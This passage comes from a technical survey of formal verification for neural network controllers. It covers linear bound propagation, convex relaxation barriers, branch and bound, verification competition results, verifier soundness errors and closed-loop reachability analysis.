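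- For the controller's output on its own, the computation gives |π(x)| ≤ 1 + α. The best slope is α = 0, which gives the exact bound of 1, and α = 1 doubles it.
- For the next state, the bound is 1 − α/2, so α = 1 is best.
- For the distance between the next state and 0.5x, which is really zero, the bound is 1/4 + |1/4 − α/2|. The best slope is α = 1/2, which still leaves an error of 1/4.

Choosing the slopes that describe the controller best in isolation can therefore give the worst description of the closed loop.

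Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes α as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient steps, as in network training. Each neuron gets its own slope for each bound. The optimisation can stop at any step, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. This variant is known as α-CROWN.

With the bounds on the neurons' inputs held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the triangle at every neuron. Gradient steps can improve those input bounds along with the slopes, which can give a tighter bound than a linear program that takes the input bounds as given. The procedure consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do in parallel, whereas standard linear program solvers make poor use of such hardware.

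### What the methods cost

The table below gives the number of basic arithmetic operations, ignoring constant factors, for layer k of a network with n neurons in every layer, all of them unstable. The last column gives the range of the next state in the running example.

| Method | Shape for an unstable ReLU | Rough cost of layer k | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | rectangle | n² | ±1.5 |
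| Zonotopes | parallelogram | k·n³ | ±0.75 |
| CROWN | two lines | k·n³ | ±1 to ±0.5, depending on α |
| Star sets, linear programming | triangle | 2n linear programs with up to k·n variables each | ±0.5 |
| Semidefinite programming | quadratic constraints that link neurons | about (k·n)³ for each bound | ±0.5 |

For the cruise controller, with five layers of 20 neurons, interval arithmetic needs a few thousand operations and CROWN roughly a hundred thousand. Linear programming requires solving about 200 programs. Any of these methods is practical for a single analysis of such a small network. The differences matter when a verifier repeats the analysis for thousands of smaller sets, as case splitting requires, or when the network is larger. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN handled a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

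Semidefinite programming is the most computationally demanding of these methods. It extends linear programming with a matrix of variables that stand for the products of pairs of neuron values, so it can express how neurons vary together. Chiu and colleagues put its practical limit at about 10,000 neurons.

The comparison uses a small image classifier and perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the sum of the squared pixel changes stays below a bound. A search for counterexamples showed that at most 54 percent of the test images could be both correctly classified and robust. α-CROWN proved this for 1.5 percent of the images in 1.2 seconds per image, linear programming for 9 percent in 75 seconds, and semidefinite programming for 53 percent in about 18 minutes.

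Euclidean limits on the input are hard to handle for the methods that use less computation. To compute its linear bounds, CROWN first encloses the round input set in a box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the round set in n dimensions. On a disc of radius 1, the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has a true minimum of −√2, about −1.41, but linear bounds computed for the surrounding square give −1.71. SDP-CROWN, the method of Chiu and colleagues, uses a semidefinite program to derive a better constant term for the same linear bounds, and in this example it finds the exact minimum. It adds only one parameter per layer, and on the image classifier it proved 32.5 percent in 2.5 seconds. This source of error doesn't arise when the input set is already a box, as in the cruise-control benchmark.

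### Where the excess comes from

All the relaxations in the table except intervals are exact on linear operations, so in a ReLU network they lose precision only at unstable neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron's relaxation error as the area between its linear bounds and the true ReLU graph.

The error depends on how far the input range extends on each side of zero. The upper line is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is |l|u/(|l| + u). For the range [−1, 1] the gap is 0.5, for [−2, 2] it is 1, and for [−0.1, 1] it is only 0.09. A larger initial set therefore widens the gap at neurons that are already unstable and makes more neurons unstable.

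Bounds get looser with depth, because loose bounds on one layer widen the computed input ranges of the next. Suppose another neuron in the running example receives x⁺ + 1. Its true input range is [0.5, 1.5], so it is stable. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 2.5], so the neuron appears to be unstable and needs its own relaxation. Setting α = 1/2 gives [0.25, 1.75], which is tight enough to show that the neuron is stable. Salman and colleagues warn that this accumulation can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks, and therefore for a controller in a loop.

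Finally, relaxing each neuron separately discards the relations between neurons in the same layer. This is why the two |x|/2 terms in the running example failed to cancel, and no choice of slope fully removes the resulting looseness.

### The single-neuron barrier

Optimising slopes is not enough to prove the third claim about the running example, that the next state equals 0.5x. The best slope still leaves an error of 1/4, and so does the linear program with a triangle at each neuron. At x = 0, both neurons actually output 0, but the triangles allow one to output 1/2 while the other outputs 0.

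Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that this limit is general. The methods then in use differed widely, and some worked with the dual of the verification problem, an equivalent formulation that assigns a multiplier to each constraint. Yet a large class of them, including CROWN and the zonotope methods, can never give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the best convex relaxation of each individual neuron. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

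This limit matters because even the best linear program can be far from exact. Salman and colleagues solved it in full for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For one network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on adversarial examples, an attack succeeded on about 16 percent of the test images, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit per image could not rule out an attack on 34 percent. The fast method could not rule one out on 71 percent, and the full linear program on 62 percent. Solving the linear program in full therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between the fast method and the exact solver.

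The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size trained with the verifier's bounds in mind. The exact error was 14.5 percent, which the full linear program bounded at 17.2 percent and the fast method at 18.3 percent. The barrier applies to every network, but the size of the gap depends on the weights.

One might hope to rewrite a troublesome network so that the triangle relaxation becomes exact. For some functions that is impossible. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds under this relaxation. A controller might need this function to apply the larger of two braking demands. The natural network is

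max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both demands lie in [0, 1], then x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1] and the upper line for the ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both demands are 1, although the true maximum is 1. The slope α does not affect this bound because it changes only the lower line.

### Relaxing more at once

One of two natural ways past the barrier is to relax several neurons together. In the running example, a joint relaxation of the two neurons can include the equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and it then gives π(x) = −x exactly. Joint relaxation doesn't necessarily help with the maximum, where there is only one unstable neuron to relax.

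The other is to relax a neuron together with all the inputs to its weighted sum. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) worked out the tightest convex relaxation of this kind when each input lies in a known interval. For the maximum, it includes the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which implies max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1. It doesn't tighten the bounds in the running example because each neuron there has only one input.

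The number of inequalities in this relaxation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A verifier doesn't have to write them all down, though, because an algorithm can find the most violated one in linear time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 digit images, leaving out those that the network misclassified. For a network with six layers of 100 neurons, the results were:

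| Method | Images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 |
| DeepPoly with the new inequalities | 279 | 8.7 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 50.5 |
| Linear program with the new inequalities | 429 | 136.7 |

The fast method with the new inequalities verified more images than the full triangle program in about a sixth of the time, so on this network it passed the barrier with a moderate amount of computation. kPoly, which relaxes groups of neurons together, verified 441 images. But a search for counterexamples found none for 842 images, so roughly 400 remained undecided even with the best of these methods.

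Applying joint relaxations to every neuron is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes computing joint bounds only for a small number of neurons, chosen by a heuristic, and using ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest.

More computation along these lines tightens the bounds, but it can't make them exact for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this even for the best possible relaxation that treats all neurons of a layer together. In its example, a first layer with two ReLU neurons can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex set that contains both must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), which the layer can't output because its two outputs add up to at most 1 whenever both are positive.

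If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the two outputs u₁ and u₂, its true minimum is 1. The sum equals 0 at (1, 1), a point that the network cannot produce but the relaxation allows, so no method that relaxes one layer at a time can prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error in the bound at least 1,000.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together would solve this example. Mao and colleagues make that approach fail by inserting layers that copy their input, which separates the two halves of the network again. Relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, still gives an arbitrarily large error on some network. Relaxing the entire network at once gives exact bounds, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that computing such a relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem.

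If P ≠ NP, the hardness theorems of the previous section imply that a fast relaxation can't always be exact. Mao and colleagues' result doesn't depend on that assumption, and it holds however long each relaxation takes to compute. Mao and colleagues also checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

Changing the network or dividing the input can make the bounds exact. Mao and colleagues show that any ReLU network can be converted into an equivalent one on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact, by adding neurons that clip the output to its true range. Building these neurons requires already knowing that range, which is what the verifier is meant to compute, so the construction is only of theoretical interest.

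Dividing the input set into pieces is practical. A single-neuron relaxation can generally guarantee exact bounds on a piece only when every neuron is stable there. The best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact when the set of possible values stays convex after every layer, which can happen even when some neurons are unstable. It therefore never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one of Mao and colleagues' examples it needs exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes longer to process.

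## Splitting the problem to tighten the bounds

The bounds in the previous section tighten as the input set shrinks. Branch and bound therefore splits the problem, but only where the bounds are inconclusive. Most leading verifiers now combine it with fast bound propagation.

### The algorithm

Suppose the claim is that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F could be the gap between two cars minus the required distance. The verifier keeps a list of open pieces, which at first contains only the whole box, and repeats four steps:

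1. Take a piece from the list and compute a lower bound on F over it.
2. If the bound is above zero, the claim holds on this piece, so discard it.
3. Otherwise, search the piece for a counterexample, for instance by running the network at the point where the bound is lowest. If F is zero or negative there, stop and report "falsified".
4. If the search finds nothing, cut the piece in two and put both parts on the list.

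The verifier returns "verified" when the list is empty, or "unknown" if time runs out first. A region that is safe by a wide margin needs only one bound computation, so the verifier does most of its work on regions where the system comes close to violating the specification.

In the running example, linear bounds with α = 1/2 enclose the next state in [−0.75, 0.75]. Splitting the start interval at x = 0 gives [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. No neuron is unstable on either piece, so the bounds are exact. They are [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], and their union is the true range, [−0.5, 0.5].

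How much a cut helps depends on its position. A cut at x = 0.5 makes the bounds exact on [0.5, 1], but both neurons remain unstable on [−1, 0.5], and the lower bound there is still −0.75. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to choose where to cut next, because a poor choice doubles the number of pieces without tightening the overall bound.

### Cutting inputs and cutting neurons

Input splitting cuts the input box along one coordinate. Neuron splitting picks an unstable neuron and separately handles the cases where its input is at least zero and at most zero. ReLU is linear in each case, so the neuron needs no relaxation.

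Each case also restricts the network's input, and a verifier loses precision if it ignores this restriction. Suppose it fixes ReLU(x) as active in the running example and bounds ReLU(−x) from below by −x/2. It then gets x⁺ ≥ x/4, which guarantees only x⁺ ≥ −0.25 over [−1, 1]. β-CROWN, which the verifier α,β-CROWN uses, subtracts βx from the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0. This cannot raise the right-hand side when x ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid for this case. With β = 1/4 the right-hand side is 0, the exact minimum. Gradient steps can adjust β along with the slopes α.

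Neuron splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Each split fixes one more neuron, so after at most k splits a branch has a single activation pattern, which one linear program can check. The tree is finite but can have up to 2^k branches.

Input splitting alone gives a weaker guarantee. It eventually proves any claim that holds with some margin, but it can run forever on a claim with no margin. Suppose the running example starts in [−1, 0.5] and the claim is that the next state equals 0.5x. Zero lies two thirds of the way along this interval, so repeated halving never cuts exactly there. One piece always contains zero in its interior, and the bounds on that piece always have a small error.

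Input splitting usually works well for networks with few inputs, and it also tightens the bounds on sines, products and other nonlinear terms in the plant's equations. Neuron splitting works better for an image classifier with thousands of inputs, because halving the range of one pixel changes little. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs when there are few of them and neurons when there are many inputs, while CORA splits inputs and neurons together.

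### How many pieces a proof needs

Consider­ing d independent copies of the running example, each with its own state in [−1, 1] and with α = 1/2 throughout, a box makes every neuron stable only if it fixes the sign of every state. Making every neuron stable in every box therefore requires 2^d boxes, or 4,096 for d = 12.

The number of boxes a proof needs depends on the claim. The claim that the next states add up to at most half the sum of the current states is true with no margin. Each state of unknown sign adds 1/4 to the error, so the proof needs all 4,096 boxes. If the claim allows an error of 1, the proof can leave four signs unknown and needs only 256 boxes.

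Another claim is that the twelve next states sum to at most 6, which is their true maximum. Without splitting, the bound is 12 × 0.75 = 9. Fixing a state as positive lowers the bound by 0.25, and fixing it as negative lowers it by 0.75. Once a branch has four negative states, its bound is 6 and it needs no further splits. The proof uses 129 boxes in total, even though this claim also has no margin.

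A verifier that handled each copy separately could prove both claims with 24 boxes, two per copy. This rarely works for a real controller, because every neuron in a layer usually depends on all the inputs. Each uncertain disturbance also adds a coordinate that the verifier may have to split.

### Older exact solvers and the move to graphics processors

Mixed-integer and SMT solvers search much the same tree. A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output y, it uses a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not:

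y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. To compute a bound, the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle from the previous section. It then splits a neuron by branching on whether its δ is 0 or 1.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats "this neuron is active" as a true-or-false variable, assigns values one after another, and calls a second procedure to check whether the choices are compatible with the arithmetic. If not, it records the conflict as a new clause. In the running example, the inputs x and −x cannot both be positive, so the solver would add the clause "not both neurons are active" and never try that combination again. The verifier NeuralSAT combines this clause learning with bound propagation.

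Both types of solver can be exact, but they scale poorly, which Li and colleagues attribute to their limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation. α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. A linear program gives a tighter bound on each piece, but bound propagation covers many more pieces in the same time, and its bounds tighten as the pieces get smaller. The older methods remain useful for small problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened the ranges of the neurons.

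### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved on networks of this size. Some of the original runs took days. Tools check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 instances.

In the 2025 competition, three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. nnenum did not use a graphics processor. On the first instance, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5. Start-up time probably accounts for much of that difference, since the organisers measured it at 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 6.0 for α,β-CROWN.

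On networks with five inputs, the loosest bounding method with splitting proved more properties in the 2026 competition than a much tighter method without it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, an unfinished tool with a graphics processor, used plain interval arithmetic with input splitting and proved 85.

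### What the competition measures

VNN-COMP 2025 compared seven tools on 25 benchmarks, 16 in a regular track and nine in an extended track. Each team could choose among three equally priced types of rented machine. One had 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two had fewer cores and a graphics processor. The proposer of a benchmark set the time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. Teams had to fix their tools' settings before they saw the final test instances. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

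α,β-CROWN won and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track. The table shows its results on ten benchmarks from both tracks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 5 | 186 | 100% | 0 |
| cersyve, safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 60 | 100% | 0 |
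| LSNC, stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 80 | 100% | 0 |
| ml4acopf, power grid | 22–402 | 69 | 91.3% | 6 |
| TinyImageNet, images | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 25 |
| CORA, images | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85.0% | 27 |
| Relusplitter, networks rewritten to be harder | 5 to about 3,000 | 220 | 77.7% | 49 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 71 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 75 |

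The four benchmarks closest to control are fully solved, and all have at most six inputs. But their claims cover only a single evaluation of a network, or of a network combined with one step of the plant, so none of them requires a proof over 50 control decisions.

The number of inputs alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since α,β-CROWN also solved all 150 instances for malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and left out images that plain CROWN could verify, so the percentages solved on those benchmarks are a poor guide to how often verification would succeed on a random image.

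In 2026, the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and thirteen tools competed. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's share rose from 64.5 to 80 percent, although the images may have differed between the two years.

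A 2026 benchmark shows that some robustness claims remain hard to settle even for networks trained with a method meant to make them easier to verify. Its proposer trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 claims, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5 percent timed out. For two networks trained on the same images, the share was 6.6 percent for the narrower one and 14.3 percent for the wider one. The competition used 60 of these claims, deliberately overrepresenting the slow and unfinished ones, and the best tool solved 38.

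### Cutting planes and clipping

A verifier can also reduce the number of pieces by tightening the relaxation on each one with cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate, so adding it removes those points. The equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x from the previous section amounts to two cutting planes. For the twelve copies, twelve of these equations replace the 4,096 boxes.

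Useful inequalities are hard to find for a trained network, but the search itself can supply some. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists when neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive. With the variables δ from above, every remaining counterexample must satisfy δ₃ + (1 − δ₇) ≤ 1, and the verifier can use this inequality on other branches. Such inequalities are similar to the clauses that an SMT solver learns from conflicts. α,β-CROWN includes a method of this type called BICCOS.

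*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. Suppose the claim in the running example is that the next state is at most 0.6. With α = 1/2, the upper bound from the previous section is

x⁺ ≤ 1/4 + x/2.

The right-hand side is at most 0.6 wherever x ≤ 0.7, so the claim holds there. The verifier can clip the start interval from [−1, 1] to [0.7, 1], where both neurons are stable and the exact maximum is 0.5. That completes the proof without a cut. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses linear inequalities to tighten the input ranges of neurons inside the network, with a procedure that runs on graphics processors and needs no external solver.

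Clipping a box is less effective when the claim involves many inputs. For twelve copies and the claim that the next states add up to at most 6, the same bound proves the claim wherever the current states add up to at most 6, which covers most of the original box. But in the remaining region, any single state can still be anywhere from −1 to 1 if the others are large enough. The smallest box around that region is therefore the original box, and the first clip removes nothing.

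The number of subproblems can fall much more than the running time. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists figures for the quadrotor stability benchmark. Plain α,β-CROWN needed 142,293,985 subproblems and 115 seconds, while adding the most thorough form of clipping reduced this to 5,334,421 subproblems and 84 seconds. That is a 27-fold drop in subproblems but only about a quarter less time, because each subproblem took about 20 times as long on average.

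On a benchmark of networks used in databases and video streaming, thorough clipping reduced the number of subproblems but made verification slower. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* lists a drop from 4,440,252 to 2,141,288 subproblems and a rise in time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A lighter form of clipping needed 2,300,894 subproblems and only 1,166 seconds. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of running time when the methods do different amounts of work on each one.

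### When "verified" is wrong

All of this assumes that the verifier implements its theory correctly. A bug can produce a false "verified", which is hard to notice. SoundnessBench tests for such errors with networks built to contain counterexamples that ordinary gradient searches are unlikely to find. All 50 of its 2025 instances had a counterexample, so any "verified" result was wrong.

α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported 12 instances as verified, and CORA found none and wrongly reported 18. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so its tool's perfect result is weaker evidence than it would be on an independent test. The 30 false verdicts are errors regardless of who designed the test.

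The competition's scoring didn't reliably catch these errors. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results under two rules for accepting counterexamples, one with no numerical tolerance and one with a tolerance of one millionth. The official ranking used the zero-tolerance rule, which counted the 30 false verdicts as correct proofs. The other rule penalised them, and NeuralSAT's score on the benchmark fell from 420 points to −1,500.

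Something similar happened on CIFAR-100, where the strict rule credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples on the same 200 instances. The two tools must therefore have received credit for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. NNV's developers say that it includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Sampling can do much worse when a tool treats it as proof. SobolBox runs a network on many chosen inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and reports "verified" if the resulting range looks safe. Its developers call these verdicts unsound. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, 403 of its 1,031 answers were wrong under the rule with tolerance.

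Rounding causes errors even in a program without bugs, because it makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a neuron's weighted sum in different orders, and in 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another.

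A tolerance doesn't fully solve this problem, because it changes the claim being checked. Even if a tool has correctly proved that an output stays below 1, a rule with a tolerance may accept an output of 0.9999999 as a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample still earns points but can no longer overturn the proof.

Rounding can also affect the proof itself. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, the true bound may be negative. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up keeps the result sound but makes it slightly looser and slower to compute. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they don't claim this for GPUs. Users can protect against small rounding errors, though not against bugs, by proving a stronger claim than necessary, such as a distance of 10.01 m where 10 m is required.

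Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN in 2026, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A count of zero does not rule out false proofs, because the organisers can identify one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They would miss a false proof on the hardest instances, where every search for a counterexample fails.

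The tool ACT looks for errors in a verifier by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the resulting values lie within the verifier's bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but passing the check doesn't prove that the verifier is correct. Verifiers would offer stronger protection if they output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. For branch and bound, the proof would have to show that the pieces cover the whole input set and that the bound on each piece is valid. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require proofs for "verified" verdicts eventually, but the 2026 competition did not require them.

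## How errors grow when the network runs in a loop

In a closed loop, the network acts many times, and the verifier starts each step from the set it computed for the previous one, including any excess in that set. An error that would be harmless in a single evaluation can therefore cause a proof to fail over 50 control decisions.

### Three sources of error

Most closed-loop tools repeat the same cycle for every control decision, a method that *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls set propagation. The tool starts with a set that contains every possible current state and bounds the network's output over that set. It then follows the plant's equations until the next decision, allowing any action within those bounds, and encloses the resulting states in a new set for the next cycle.

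Relaxing the network makes the range of actions too wide. Integrating the plant's equations adds another error. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, so the tool approximates the motion by a polynomial in time and adds a bound on the approximation error. The remaining error arises when the tool stores the state and the action as two separate ranges, or replaces the set of states with a simpler shape. Either step discards information about which values occur together, so the tool includes combinations that never occur.

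The running example separates these errors neatly. It has no integration error: if the plant is ẋ = u and the controller holds its action for half a second, the next state is exactly x + 0.5u. Because ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z) for positive r, every bound on [−r, r] is r times the bound on [−1, 1]. Each method therefore multiplies the radius of the set by the same factor at every step:

| Method | Factor per step | Radius after ten steps from [−1, 1] |
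|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| Linear bounds with slope 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056 |
| Plain intervals | 1.5 | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 |

The linear bounds place the next state within 0.5x ± r/4. They preserve how the action depends on the state, so the extra r/4 comes entirely from relaxing the two neurons. Interval arithmetic finds the exact range of actions but discards which action goes with which state. This loss causes all of its overestimate, which is large enough to make a system that converges to zero appear to diverge.

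After ten steps the linear bounds are 58 times too wide, but they still shrink, so they prove that the state converges. Whether the factor is below 1 often matters more than the size of each error. Suppose integrating the plant added an error of 0.01 at every step. If the factor a is below 1, the accumulated error would level off at 0.01/(1 − a), which is 0.02 for the exact method and 0.04 for the linear bounds. With a factor of 1.5, the accumulated error would add 1.1 to the radius after ten steps and keep growing.

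### The wrapping effect

A tool can lose the dependence between variables even when there is no controller. For example, a plant might rotate its state, a point in the plane, by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. The initial set is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. After one step, the corners of the square lie on the axes, √2 from the origin. A tool that stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes has to enclose this square in a box √2 times as wide as the original. At the next step, it rotates this larger box and encloses it again. This growth, called the wrapping effect, makes the computed box 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set is back where it started.

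Shorter steps make this error worse. If the plant makes the same full turn in 360 steps of one degree, each box is less than 2 percent wider than the last, but the final box is about 480 times as wide as it should be. But shorter steps also reduce the error from integrating the plant, so a tool that re-encloses the set at every step has to balance the two errors.

Oscillating machines rotate their state in this way. TORA, a common benchmark, is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, and the controller steadies the cart by turning the weight. The cart's position and velocity rotate around each other at about one radian per second. With one decision per second for 20 seconds, boxing the set after each decision would multiply its width by cos 1 + sin 1 ≈ 1.38 per step, or about 640 over the whole run, if one ignores the weak pull of the weight. The ARCH-COMP version starts with ranges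 0.1 wide and requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2, so boxes that grow this much cannot prove the requirement.

For a linear plant, the remedy is to keep the original box, multiply the matrices of the successive steps, and compute an enclosure only at the end. The matrices for eight 45-degree rotations multiply to the identity, so the final box is exact. POLAR-Express does the same with errors inside the network, where each later layer's weights stretch and rotate them. This makes its running time grow with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

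### Passing on a function instead of a range

An obvious way to build a closed-loop verifier is to pass the range of actions computed by a tool that bounds networks to a tool that handles differential equations. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) tried this on TORA with a controller of 300 neurons. They used Sherlock, which finds tight output ranges with a mixed-integer solver, and Flow*, a reachability tool for differential equations. The starting box was only 0.01 wide in each direction, yet the computed set grew out of control after two decisions. Sherlock's ranges are tight, so most of this growth comes from losing track of which action goes with which state.

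Their own method passes on a formula. It fits a polynomial to sampled outputs of the network over the current set and then computes a rigorous bound on the largest difference between polynomial and network. For a TORA starting box 0.1 wide, leaving out quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001, the network's output is

0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄, with an error of at most about 0.018.

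Over this box the linear terms vary by ±0.22, about twelve times the formula's error. A tool that uses only the range has to treat all of that variation as unknown. With such formulas, the analysis covered all 20 decisions, starting from a box ten times as wide as the one on which the simple combination had failed. It took 37 seconds, 80 percent of which was spent bounding the error.

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomial's variables are usually the coordinates of the starting state, so the model describes how each later state depends on the starting state. In the running example, linear bounds with slope 1/2 give the Taylor model 0.5x₀ ± 0.25 after one step and about 0.001x₀ ± 0.055 after ten. By then the error interval makes up almost the whole set.

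Curved polynomials can reduce this error. On [−1, 1] the straight line (1 + x)/2 lies above ReLU(x) by up to 1/2, and the parabola (1 + x)²/4 by at most 1/4. POLAR-Express uses polynomials of this kind, called Bernstein polynomials. In the running example the x² terms of the two neurons cancel, and one step gives 0.5x₀ ± 0.125. Degree-4 polynomials narrow the error only to ±0.094. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of variables, from up to 15 for a degree-4 polynomial in two variables to 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve.

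Wang and colleagues' comparison of seven tools on 30 problems shows how much it helps to keep the dependence. POLAR-Express settled all 30, proving 26 claims true and finding violations in the other four. As a baseline, they joined α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier for single networks, to Flow* and passed only ranges between the two. This combination proved none of the 26 true claims and found two of the four violations. It was also slow, because a loose set takes longer to push through the plant's equations. On a cruise-control problem it had no answer after 30 minutes, while POLAR-Express needed three seconds. The team that built POLAR-Express also ran the other tools, so their ranking should be treated with some caution, but the baseline's failure agrees with what Dutta and colleagues had seen four years earlier.

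CROWN-Reach, a newer tool from the α,β-CROWN team, combines much the same methods in a different way. It keeps the linear functions that CROWN computes and inserts them into Flow*'s Taylor models. In ARCH-COMP 2026, it verified the cruise-control benchmark in 2.9 seconds.

The earlier *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) avoids joining two kinds of tool by rewriting the network as a differential equation. The sigmoid activation is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a fixed z, let g(s) = σ(sz) as s runs from 0 to 1. Then g starts at 1/2, ends at σ(z), and changes at the rate z·g·(1 − g). A tool for plants can therefore carry a set through the network one layer at a time and then through the plant. The running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, while that of a mixed-integer method grew exponentially, although the mixed-integer method was faster on small and shallow networks.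 ReLU has no such equation, so the approach works only for smooth activations.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. If x = e₁, where e₁ is one of the shared unknowns, an ordinary zonotope has to enclose x² with a new unknown, which loses the relation between x² and x. A polynomial zonotope keeps e₁² as a term, so it can also represent curved sets. Terms accumulate with every neuron and time step, and a tool has to merge the small ones occasionally to stay fast, which brings back some of the wrapping.

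JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and converts between them at every decision. Wang and colleagues count it among the tools that mainly pass on ranges.

Even plain boxes can keep part of the dependence. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) tracks only two opposite corners of a box, which takes a single simulation with twice as many state variables. Suppose the network of the running example acts continuously, so that ẋ = π(x), and the current box is [−r, r]. The upper end can only move outwards if states at that end do, and there π(r) = −r, so evaluating the network only at the ends makes the box shrink at exactly the right rate. If the upper end instead moved at the largest rate that π takes anywhere in the box, which is r, the box would grow.

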